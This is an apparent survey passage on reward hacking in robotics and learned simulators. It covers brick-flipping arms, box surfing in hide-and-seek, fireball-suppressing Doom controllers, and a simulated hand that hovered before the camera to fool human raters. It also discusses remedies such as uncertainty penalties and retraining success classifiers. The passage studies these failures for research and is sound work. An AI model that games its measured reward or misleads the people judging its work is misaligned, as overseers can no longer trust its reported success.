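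Without the height rule, the method also found the hip slide, in which the humanoid slides with its torso and hands in the air and each foot touches the ground only a tiny part of the time. The researchers later told Dharna and colleagues that they had thought a contact time of zero was impossible, since a walking robot has to put its feet down. The published paper doesn't report this run, so there are no figures for the humanoid's speed or for how its reward compared with that of a walking gait.

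The humanoid did move forward, but without an upright posture. The researchers had deliberately stopped requiring that posture, which the height rule had enforced, so it is debatable whether the gait counts as cheating.

### The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows

A different kind of search had already found a similar gait. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted a physical six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage, so they first used a simulator to build a map of gaits it could fall back on. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to existing gaits, and for each combination of foot-contact times it kept the gait that travelled furthest in five seconds. Five levels of contact for each of six feet gave 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the finished map held about 13,000 gaits.

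One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, the team thought this was impossible. The algorithm found a gait anyway. In the video, the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The contact measurement skipped the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position didn't affect the result.

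The search scored gaits by distance and used foot contact only to sort them, so it did not reward the robot for keeping its feet up. The researchers had assumed that no feet on the ground meant no walking, but neither the foot-contact label nor the score depended on which way up the robot was.

The elbow walk was found in simulation. In 240 experiments on hardware, Cully and colleagues let the robot choose gaits from the map and try them. The experiments covered an undamaged robot, four kinds of damage and a makeshift repair. A damaged robot typically found a working gait in about a minute. These results show that a map built in simulation can be useful on a physical robot, but not that the upside-down gait would work there. The physical robot also carried a camera on top of its body, which would have been underneath in an upside-down gait.

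The robot used images from its camera to estimate how far it had moved. Damage sometimes made the robot flip over, and the software could then report that it had travelled several metres forwards or backwards. Even the robot's fast gaits covered only about 1.8 metres in a five-second test, so a fall could have scored higher than any real walk. To prevent this, Cully and colleagues counted any distance below zero or above 2 metres as zero, though this rule would not have caught a false reading of 1.5 metres.

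### What the sensors miss

In a well-known anecdote, the owner of a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner supposedly trained it to drive fast without bumping into things and penalised it whenever its bumper registered a collision. The bumper covered only the front, so the robot learned to drive backwards and its collisions went undetected. There is no traceable experiment behind the story.

A robot penalised only for collisions at its front can earn more by driving in reverse. Suppose it earns 1 point for each second it keeps moving and loses 5 each time something presses its front bumper. If it drives forwards and has one collision every 20 seconds, it earns 15 points in that time. In reverse it can earn 20, however often it hits furniture, provided it keeps moving. Raising the penalty strengthens the incentive to reverse, because it lowers the reward for driving forwards and leaves the reward for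 reversing unchanged.

If the designer measures speed by how fast the wheels turn, a robot can back into a wall and collect full reward while its wheels spin in place. A robot stuck against the wall stops receiving reward if the designer instead measures how far it moves across the room.

A robot can drive backwards without gaming its task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes physical two-wheeled robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built to drive towards a light. An evolutionary algorithm set the connections between their light sensors and their wheels, and some of the robots drove to the light in reverse, which still achieved what their designers wanted. In the Roomba story, by contrast, the robot avoids the penalty by reversing but still collides with things.

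Sensors can also miss a failure because they measure for too short a time. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic circuit to produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. The scoring program sampled the output for 2 milliseconds, long enough for about 50 cycles, and gave some credit for any measurable signal. One circuit acted as a radio. It amplified signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn an almost perfect score. An oscilloscope then showed that the frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit wasn't a robot and the algorithm wasn't reinforcement learning, but the experiment shows that a measurement can fail this way on real hardware.

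### Which action changes only the measurement?

In each of these cases, some action changes the quantity that the designer measured without bringing about what the designer wanted.

| Case | Setting | Measured | Wanted | What changes only the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego arm | Simulation | Height of the brick's bottom face | A brick in the gripper | Flipping the brick |
| Humanoid without a height rule | Simulation | Forward progress | Upright walking, in the usual version of the task | Sliding on the hips |
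| Six-legged robot after damage | Physical | Distance estimated from camera images | Distance walked | Flipping over |
| Vacuum cleaner | Physical (anecdote) | Contact with the front bumper | Fewer collisions | Driving in reverse |
| Evolved circuit | Physical | Signal over 2 milliseconds | A steady signal of its own | Amplifying radio signals |

A designer can look for actions that satisfy the measurement without doing the task before training starts. Ordinary experience doesn't help much with this, because people seldom have a reason to do things like raise one face of a brick without picking up the brick.

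Closing one loophole may also leave another open. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how the researcher Krcah used an evolutionary algorithm to design the bodies and movements of simulated creatures that were supposed to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. The algorithm produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked off and toppled head first, swinging the foot of the pole high into the air. The Lego arm's score had the same flaw, since it also depended on the height of a part that started at the bottom and could be raised by turning upside down. Judging by their scores, the new creatures jumped nearly ten times as high as before, and Krcah discovered the somersault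 only when he watched them move.

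## Do tricks learned in simulation work on real robots?

Some tricks would work on real robots and some would not. A physical arm could flip a brick over just as the simulated one did, because that trick relies only on a badly chosen reward. But in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, agents used a mistake in the simulator to ride across the floor on a box by pushing on themselves, which no physical robot can do.

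### How a simulator's errors become exploits

Researchers can run thousands of simulated robots at once, and falls don't damage any hardware. But the policy learns in approximate physics, which is often least accurate where the robot touches something. MuJoCo, a simulator common in robotics research, lets hard objects overlap slightly and then pushes them apart. Simulators usually reduce friction to a few fixed numbers, but the friction of a real floor varies with dust and wear. A simple simulated motor immediately delivers whatever force the policy commands, while a real one responds late, can overheat and has slack in its gears.

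Many such simulator errors would do little harm if policies met them only by chance, but training steers policies towards them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about learned simulators, in which a policy "actively searches for actions that maximize predicted return" and so finds where the predictions are too favourable.

Suppose 1,000 possible behaviours would each score 50 on the physical robot, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. The behaviour that looks best in the simulator will score about 82 there but still only 50 on the robot. With only ten behaviours to choose from, the best would score about 65 in the simulator. A more thorough search therefore widens the gap between simulated and real scores, even when the simulator has no overall bias.

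### Surfing on boxes and pushing ramps through walls

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. After a head start, the hiders earned +1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise. The seekers earned the opposite. Neither team was rewarded for using the boxes and ramps around them.

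In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to build forts out of boxes after about 25 million episodes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and after 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. By 380 million episodes in all, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the hiders' fort. The researchers had not expected any new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps.

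To move forwards, a person has to push something else backwards, usually the floor. Someone who stands on a box and pulls at it doesn't move, because the forces between the person and the box cancel out. In the hide-and-seek game, each agent is a sphere, and its movement action applies a force directly to it whether or not it is on the ground. Nothing receives an opposite push, so an agent standing on a box can grip it and take it along as it moves. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their fort, although teams of one or two often ran out of time.

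The hiders also found an exploit. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle and it went through the wall, so the seekers could not use it. MuJoCo's soft contacts probably explain this, since a wall that resists with limited force can let an object through.

The reward was not the problem in either case. The seekers were supposed to find the hiders, and surfing helped them do it. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's blog post about the project, says that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or its physics engine in ways nobody intended.

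### What a test on hardware can reveal

When a designer runs a policy on a physical robot and calculates the same reward there, the return will fall if the policy relies on false physics. If the policy instead exploits the reward, its return may stay high while the task remains undone. A high return on hardware therefore doesn't show that a policy has learned the task, so it helps to check the outcome separately. *CriticHack* did this by counting wrong-object attempts on a Franka arm.

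A drop in return on the real robot doesn't prove that a policy exploited the simulator, because ordinary errors in simulated friction or motor response can make a legitimate gait perform worse. The Open Ant policies ranked differently on hardware than in simulation, with no sign of gaming.

Some tricks may depend on both the task's rules and the simulator's physics. The simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips exploited the lack of a rule about posture, which a physical robot could do too. Whether the physical robot would move depends on how its hips grip a real floor and how much force its motors can produce.

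### Learned world models

Researchers can train a simulator instead of writing one by hand. A world model is a neural network that learns from recorded rollouts to predict what happens next, and a policy can then practise on its predictions. The model's errors tend to be worst in situations that the recordings do not cover. Training can lead the policy into those situations, because the recordings contain no data to correct an overly favourable prediction there.

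Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) contains an early example, from a video game rather than a robot. In one scenario of the shooting game *Doom*, the player has to dodge fireballs and is scored on the number of steps survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rollouts of random play and used them to train a network to predict the next moment of the game, including whether the player would die. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small controller entirely on these predictions.

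In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that stopped the monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make the fireball disappear by moving a certain way. The controller received the network's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

They made the exploit harder by adding randomness to the predictions. A setting called the temperature controls how much:

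| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller trained in a predicted version of the game, then moved to the actual game, where random play scores 210. A temperature setting controlled how random the predicted game was. At 0.1, the monsters in the predicted game never fired, whatever the controller did, so the controller earned a nearly perfect score there without learning to dodge. At 1.15, the predicted game was harder than the actual one, and the controller did better after the move. Higher temperatures made the predicted game too hard to learn much from.

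### How far robot policies exploit world models

Many recent world models for robots generate video. The model takes a camera image and a series of actions and predicts the frames that should follow. Another network then classifies those frames as success or failure. Several groups use this setup to improve vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These policies are usually first trained to copy human demonstrations.

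A common error is to show a success that would not happen. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared generated videos with the true results of the same actions in a simulator, for two-armed tasks. The line that best fits the baseline predictions is

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

By this formula, a policy that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would appear to succeed about 18 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, about 91 per cent. The errors were largest for weak policies because the generated videos showed the task being completed after the robot had failed to grasp the object. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points.

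*ReCal-VLA* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a policy, unlike those above, learns from such videos. The study used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and treated its simulator as the real environment. On the tasks that involve different objects, a policy trained only in the world model appeared to succeed about 85 per cent of the time, while its true success rate stalled at 68.8 per cent. The final evaluation gave 77.6 per cent, so the gap apparently depends on when it is measured.

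Some errors do more damage than others. Chang and colleagues' method runs a group of attempts from the same starting position, subtracts the group's average outcome from each outcome and divides by the standard deviation. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive scores more likely. Here is an invented group of four, in which the world model mistakes one failure for a success:

| Attempt | True outcome | Score from true outcomes | World model's outcome | Score from the world model |
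|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | +1.73 | Success | +1 |
| B | Failure | −0.58 | Success | +1 |
| C | Failure | −0.58 | Failure | −1 |
| D | Failure | −0.58 | Failure | −1 |

Training on the world model's scores would reinforce B's failed actions as strongly as A's successful ones. If the model had shown all four attempts succeeding, every score would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from this group. A model that is wrong about only some attempts is therefore more dangerous than one that is equally optimistic about all of them.

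### Adding real data

Chang and colleagues mixed attempts in the world model with attempts in LIBERO's simulator. Averaged over four sets of tasks, success rose from 61.2 per cent with the world model alone to 68.8 per cent. To decide how much the world model's scores should count, they replayed recorded actions through it and compared its scores, a, with the true scores, b. They then multiplied its scores by

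w = Σab / Σa²

In the example above, w is about 0.58. When w is below 0.5, using the world model's scores at full strength gives a larger squared error than ignoring them. On one set of tasks, w stayed below 0.5 throughout training.

The weighting itself contributed little. On that set of tasks, adding simulator attempts raised success from 75.2 to 80.6 per cent, and the weighting raised it only to 81.4. Directing the simulator attempts towards tasks with mixed results brought it to 85.0. Training only on simulator attempts, but 3.5 times as many, gave a higher average across all four sets, 77.2 per cent. World models thus greatly reduced the need for real experience but did not fully replace it.

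New data from the improved policy seems to help more than extra data from the old one. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also treated LIBERO as the real environment, and during training, success in the world model rose while true success lagged. When the world model was trained on 1,500 rollouts from the original policy, the final policy succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time on two sets of tasks. Adding 1,000 more rollouts from the same policy raised this only to 77.5 per cent. When the extra 1,000 came from the partly trained policy instead, success reached 82.5 per cent, and the gap between success in the world model and true success narrowed.

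Some attempts also began just before the point where the policy often failed. The model builds each new stretch of video on its own earlier frames, so errors accumulate in a long video, and starting later gives them less time to build up. Without these later starts, the success rate was 79.7 per cent.

Several groups have tested the resulting policies on physical robots:

| Experiment on physical robots | Starting policy | Ordinary world model | World model with corrections or real data |
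|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Franka arm | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Piper arm | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |
| Chang and colleagues, folding a T-shirt | 58% | 68% | 84% |

In the T-shirt experiment, the policy that scored 84 per cent used 44 physical attempts in training, while a policy trained on 160 physical attempts alone scored 86 per cent. Chang and colleagues trained each policy once and tested it 50 times, so the two scores differ by a single attempt. Even the rise from 58 to 68 per cent is a difference of only five attempts and could be luck.

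Other results also suggest that correcting a world model helps policies trained in it succeed on real robots. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that correcting a world model's physical dynamics raised success on a real robot by 12 percentage points over training in the uncorrected model. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) used simulated examples to correct a world model's predictions of what different actions would do from the same state. Policies trained in the corrected model succeeded in 76.5 per cent of 200 physical trials, compared with 46.0 per cent for the original model. The operator did not know which policy was running.

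On average, the ordinary world models in the table still produced better policies than the ones they started with. The failure in *Doom* was much worse, as the controller ended up no better than random play. Starting from human demonstrations may help, because the policy can already do part of the task and begins in situations the model has seen. Better results from a corrected model do not prove that the policy had been exploiting the old one, since wrong predictions can also harm training without earning the policy extra reward.

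### Penalising uncertain predictions

Another approach is to make the policy pay for entering situations that the world model predicts badly. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained five prediction networks for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Where the recordings give them little to go on, the five tend to disagree. The policy's reward at each step becomes

r̃ = r − λu

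Here r is the original reward, u measures the disagreement and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An invented example shows why λ needs tuning. Suppose exploiting an error earns 1.0 per step with a disagreement of 1.0, walking earns 0.6 with a disagreement of 0.3, and standing still earns 0.1 with none:

| λ | Exploiting an error | Walking | Standing still | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Exploiting |
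| 1 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Walking |
| 2 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | Standing |

Li and colleagues found the same pattern. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the world model but collided with things or failed to walk when tested outside it. At 1.0 the robot learned to walk, and at 2.0 or above it often stood in place. They call the test conditions "real dynamics", which may not mean the physical robot. In a separate experiment, they trained a policy on about an hour of recordings from a physical ANYmal and ran it on the hardware. They show the result in a video but don't report a success rate.

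A reproduction in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) also found that a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between reward in the world model and reward in simulation, though it lowered the reward in the world model too. The effect of setting λ = 1 depends on how the code measures disagreement. According to *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), the paper's formula uses the variance, but the released code uses the standard deviation, which the first author confirms is intended. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the variance is 0.01, so the printed formula would give a penalty ten times weaker.

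Checking whether networks disagree can also miss errors, because networks trained on the same recordings may all make the same mistake. Using several networks does not guarantee better decisions either. In simulated navigation tests for *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), a group of three networks predicted more accurately than one of the single networks, but the robot collided with something in 38 per cent of episodes when it planned with the group, compared with 14 per cent when it planned with that single network.

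### What changes on hardware

Training on a physical robot avoids the errors in a simulator's physics, but it also exposes the learning algorithm to effects that nobody thought to simulate. The best example is the evolved circuit in Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, which picked up radio signals from nearby computers. According to Dharna and colleagues, Bird and Layzell deliberately left out capacitors, which such circuits normally need to keep time. The evolved circuit instead used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. A simulation would hardly have included the computers in the room, and the trick would presumably have failed without them.

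Physical training allows far fewer attempts than simulation. Chang and colleagues' robot took about 70 minutes for a training round of 16 attempts, and someone had to lay out the T-shirt by hand. At that rate, the 380 million episodes that preceded box surfing would take more than 3,000 years. A robot that learns only on hardware is therefore unlikely to find a trick that takes so many attempts, but it can find easy ones, as the Lego robot did when it drove back and forth along its path.

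Noisy sensors and imprecise motors can make a delicate trick, such as pushing a ramp at exactly the right angle, hard to repeat. But noise can also create false reward, as when the six-legged robot's camera software recorded a fall as travel.

Hardware also wears out, so a behaviour can work on a physical robot and still be unacceptable. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Haarnoja and colleagues trained small humanoids in simulation to play soccer, then ran the policies on physical robots. They report that energetic gaits and kicks put so much stress on the knees that gears broke, so they added a penalty for peaks in the force at the joints. The robots really were walking and kicking, so this was not much of a trick, but the original reward did not account for the cost of repairs.

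Few of the best-known cases are physical, which may simply reflect how little trial and error takes place on hardware.

| Case | Setting | What earned reward or a high score | Does it need false physics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lego robot reverses along its path | Physical | Staying on the path | No |
| Bicycle circles near its start | Simulated | Riding towards the goal | No |
| Soccer player vibrates beside the ball | Probably simulated | Touching the ball | No |
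| Arm flips a brick | Simulated | Height of the brick's bottom face | No |
| Gripper blocks the camera's view of an object | Simulated | A person's judgement of video clips | No |
| Humanoid slides on its hips | Simulated | Moving forwards | Unknown |
| Six-legged robot walks on its elbows (evolutionary search) | Simulated | Distance travelled | Unknown |
| Seekers surf on boxes | Simulated | Seeing the hiders | Yes |
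| Hiders push ramps through walls | Simulated | Staying out of sight | Yes |
| Circuit amplifies radio signals (evolutionary search) | Physical | A steady signal over 2 milliseconds | No |

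## What happens when a person or a learned model judges success from images?

A simulator records where every object is, so a program can look up whether a cup is in the sink. Outside a simulator, there is no such record, but researchers can add sensors for a particular task. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists thermal cameras that track liquids, motion-capture systems that track objects and accelerometers that detect whether a door is open. But each new task needs its own equipment, and a simpler substitute can lead the robot to fail the task. In one of the paper's tests, a physical Sawyer arm had to drape a cloth over a box. When its reward depended only on how close the gripper was to a goal position, the arm moved the gripper there in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth.

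Many groups now take the reward from camera images, because problems like the one with the box are visible to anyone looking. A person can score the images, but training involves too many of them, so a neural network called a reward model usually does most of the scoring. It may learn from people's judgements, example pictures or videos of robots at work. A policy can earn reward without doing the task if the people misjudge what they see, or if the model gives high scores to images unlike those it learned from.

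### The hand that seemed to hold an object

The best-known case of a misled human judge comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play video games without a hand-written reward. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and either picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them.

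The reward model assigns a reward to every step. Adding up the rewards in each clip gives two totals, R₁ and R₂, and the model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the predicted rewards for two clips total 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first clip is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards so that the predictions match people's answers. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards, and its new behaviour supplies clips for the next comparisons. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most.

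Training on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched training on the true reward across a set of simulated robot tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it appeared on screen to be holding it. Dharna and colleagues attribute the mistake to people watching from a single viewpoint.

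A single camera image gives little information about depth. Suppose the object is 100 cm from the camera and the hand is 80 cm away on the same line of sight. The hand covers the object in the image, just as it might during a real grasp. The hand looks 25 per cent larger than it would at the object's distance, but someone judging a two-second clip of an unfamiliar scene could easily miss that.

The reward model may have made no error of its own here. If people cannot distinguish hovering from grasping, they will choose each about half the time, and the reward model fits those answers best by giving both clips the same total reward. The policy then gets no extra reward for learning to grasp, which is harder. Collecting more comparisons from the same camera would only reinforce the equal rewards.

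OpenAI's team therefore added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier for the evaluators to estimate, and they report that this addressed the problem. The fix was easy because the scene was simulated and someone had already noticed the hovering.

More feedback helps when people judge correctly but the reward model has generalised badly from their answers. Christiano and colleagues tested having people compare clips only at the start of training. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips contained little of this later behaviour, so the reward model had not been trained to penalise it. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind also note that further feedback can correct a reward model once a policy starts exploiting it.

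### Classifiers trained on pictures of success

Comparing clips takes time, and for many tasks a few photographs show the goal well enough. A success classifier is a network trained on example images to estimate the probability p that an image shows a finished task. The reward is often log p, which is about −4.6 when p is 1 per cent, −0.7 at 50 per cent and close to 0 as p approaches 100 per cent. If p rises gradually as the robot gets closer to finishing, log p also works as a shaping reward.

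The classifier can fail because training a policy changes the images it receives. A designer might collect photographs of books on a shelf and of books elsewhere, and the classifier might sort similar photographs almost perfectly. But the robot will also produce images unlike any in the collection, perhaps with the book pressed against the camera or the arm blocking the shelf. The classifier was never trained on what its output p should be for such images, and for some of them p will be high by accident.

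A robot can learn to exploit a classifier's mistakes even when they are rare. Suppose tests before training show that a classifier is 99.9 per cent accurate on images of unfinished attempts, mistakenly giving a high score to 1 in 1,000. A run of 19,000 steps, about the length of one of Singh and colleagues' physical experiments, would contain around 19 of these mistakes even if the policy never changed. Training makes the actions that led to them more likely, so their share grows.

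*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem of policies fooling a success classifier by retraining the classifier throughout training. The method, VICE, uses the designer's examples as successes and the policy's own recent states as failures. If the policy reaches a state whose image the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that image soon appears among the failures and its score falls, which pushes the policy toward other behavior.

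This sounds self-defeating, because the policy's real successes also go in as failures. A simplified calculation shows why it can still work. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of examples and policy images, and cannot tell the robot's real successes from the designer's examples. If a fraction b of the policy's images show real success, the best estimate of p for such an image is

p = 1 / (1 + b)

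The score for an image of real success is 0.99 when 1 per cent of the images show success, 0.80 when 25 per cent do and 0.50 when all of them do. The score for a misleading image that resembles none of the examples falls to zero, however often the image occurs, so real success still scores higher.

In simulation, Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose failures came from a policy that acted at random. They also trained policies on a ground-truth completion signal, which paid 1 whenever the agent really was at the goal. The figures are final distances to the goal, so lower is better:

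| Simulated task | Fixed classifier | Policy's own states as failures | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot crawls to a point 3 m away | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushes an object to a target | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot trained with the fixed classifier travelled hardly any distance. The distance alone doesn't show whether it had found states that the classifier wrongly judged successful or had simply never learned to crawl. VICE did better than training on the true signal in two tasks, which suggests that some of its benefit came from giving the policy partial credit.

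With only a few examples, the classifier can often tell the robot's successes from the designer's, although the calculation above assumed it could not. It might pick up on the lighting in the photographs, or memorise them, and then give a low score to everything the robot does. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) describes this as the opposite of reward "delusions", its term for errors that a policy can exploit. The paper proposes treating the policy's states as unlabelled, meaning some are failures and some may be successes, and reports that this reduces both problems.

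Singh and colleagues got the missing labels from a person. At fixed intervals, their system picked the image with the highest estimated probability of success since the last query and asked the person whether it showed success, yes or no. They had also tried asking about the images on which the classifier was least certain, a common choice in machine learning, but this worked less well. A policy exploits images that the classifier confidently mistakes for successes, and these are among the images with the highest scores.

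They tested four versions on the physical Sawyer arm, with 80 success images for each task and ten trials of each final policy:

| Physical task | Questions in a run | Fixed classifier | Questions only | Own states as failures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

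In the combined version, a person's answer changes the training data only when it is "yes", which adds the robot's own success to the examples. An image labelled "no" already counts as a failure. The improvement over using the policy's own states alone must therefore come from the successes that people confirmed. People labelled fewer than 1 in 200 of the images in each run, so this took little effort. Ten trials is a small test, but the difference between no successes and ten out of ten is hard to explain by luck.

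These results do not show what the robots with fixed classifiers did instead of the task. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) provides more direct evidence of exploitation on a physical robot. Its experiments also used a Sawyer arm, which lifted and stacked objects, handled cloth and inserted a USB plug.

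Cabi and colleagues had annotators watch videos of the robot and draw a curve under each one to show how close the robot was to finishing at each moment. Annotators mostly agreed on which moments of a video were better but used the scale differently, so the reward model was trained mainly on order. If the curve put one frame more than 0.2 above another from the same video, the model was trained to give the higher frame a reward at least 0.1 greater. The finished model then scored a large store of old recordings, including those from other tasks, and a new policy learned from the scored recordings without moving the robot.

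When the team then ran the early policies on the robot, the policies often exploited delusions, in which the reward model gave high rewards to undesired behaviour. An annotator drew curves for some of the new episodes, and the team retrained the reward model and then the policy. This cycle typically took place two or three times per task before the reward predictions were satisfactory. The problem was therefore routine on real hardware, and people could correct it with modest effort if somebody watched the robot.

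### Reward models that take an instruction

A classifier trained to recognize books on shelves won't work for mugs. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to avoid training a new classifier for each task by using vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of images and text and can answer written questions about a picture or video. A designer can describe a task in words, give the model a video of the robot, and turn the model's answer into a reward.

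RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2026, is a learned model that judges success from video. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a version of the open model Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, trained further on a large set of robot data. It takes a video and an instruction and outputs a whole number from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the final state shows no change relevant to the goal, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, and 5 means every requirement is met.

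Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, start from the same Qwen model but train three separate judges:

| Judge | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | An earlier and a later image | +1 if the later image is closer to the goal, −1 if the earlier one is |
| Progress | The current image | A score from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 |
| Completion | The current image | 1 if the task is finished, 0 if not |

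Each judge also receives the instruction, and may receive the first image of the episode for reference. The training videos come from 24 sources: 20 sets of recordings from physical robots, two of people handling objects and two from simulators. Wu and colleagues took eleven evenly spaced frames from each video and labelled them automatically by their position in time, from 0.0 for the first frame to 1.0 for the last.

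Elapsed time is a convenient but rough label for progress. It keeps rising even when a robot pauses, or drops an object and picks it up again. The last frame may not show success. Cabi and colleagues found that about 15 per cent of the human demonstrations in their data ended without completing the task. If some of the 24 sources contain such failures, a model trained on time labels learns to give them the highest score.

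The resulting scores are noisy. On test images, the progress judge was off by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.38 for the original Qwen model. If the test images are spread evenly over the eleven labels, always answering 0.5 would give a smaller average error, 0.27, but would be useless as a reward because it could not distinguish a good state from a bad one. For the comparison judge, Wu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.296, up from 0.257, which corresponds to ordering roughly 65 per cent of pairs correctly instead of 63.

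In simulated tasks that were not part of the training data, policies trained with each of the three judges still had a higher average success rate than the policy they started from, and the progress judge led to the highest rate. On physical robots, Wu and colleagues trained policies to copy recorded actions and used the progress scores to weight each action. This improved performance on all four tasks they tried. It is also a safer way to use an unreliable judge, because a policy that copies recordings has less opportunity to search for images that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

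The form of a judge's output can create a loophole even if every answer is correct. The comparison judge gives the same +1 for a small advance as for a large one. In principle, a robot could approach a cup slowly, receiving +1 in each of five comparisons, then pull back quickly, receiving −1 in each of two, and gain 3 per cycle. This is a reward loop like the simulated bicycle's. A progress score given at every step creates a different problem. A robot can collect 0.9 repeatedly by waiting in a state that looks nearly finished, and if finishing ends the episode, waiting may bring more total reward than finishing.

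### Rising reward and no success

Gumbsch and colleagues used an unmodified vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to judge whether a simulated Sawyer arm had picked up a nut and placed it on a peg. At every step, the model received five frames from the episode so far and an ordinary description of the task. It answered 1 for finished or 0 for unfinished, and the policy received that answer as its reward. Across five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the arm never completed the task.

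They trace this to false positives. The model often marked attempts as finished too early, for instance as soon as the arm had picked up the nut. To measure these errors, they cut demonstrations into clips that stopped at different moments and compared the model's answers with the correct ones.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model alone and rewrites the instruction. A second vision-language model receives a labelled demonstration, the current instruction, its error rates and five clips that the judge got wrong. It then proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it scores higher on

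score = true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

The score adds the true negative rate, the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects, to 0.01 times the true positive rate, the share of finished clips it correctly accepts. Accepting one more unfinished clip in every hundred therefore lowers the score by as much as going from recognising no successes to recognising all of them raises it. An instruction that makes the judge always answer "no" scores 1.00 out of 1.01, and a search that reaches such an instruction rarely moves away from it. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the 100-step search ten times from different starting points and keep the best result.

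On four simulated tasks, with three demonstrations each, the rewritten instructions removed every false positive from the demonstration clips:

| Simulated task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Place a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
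| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

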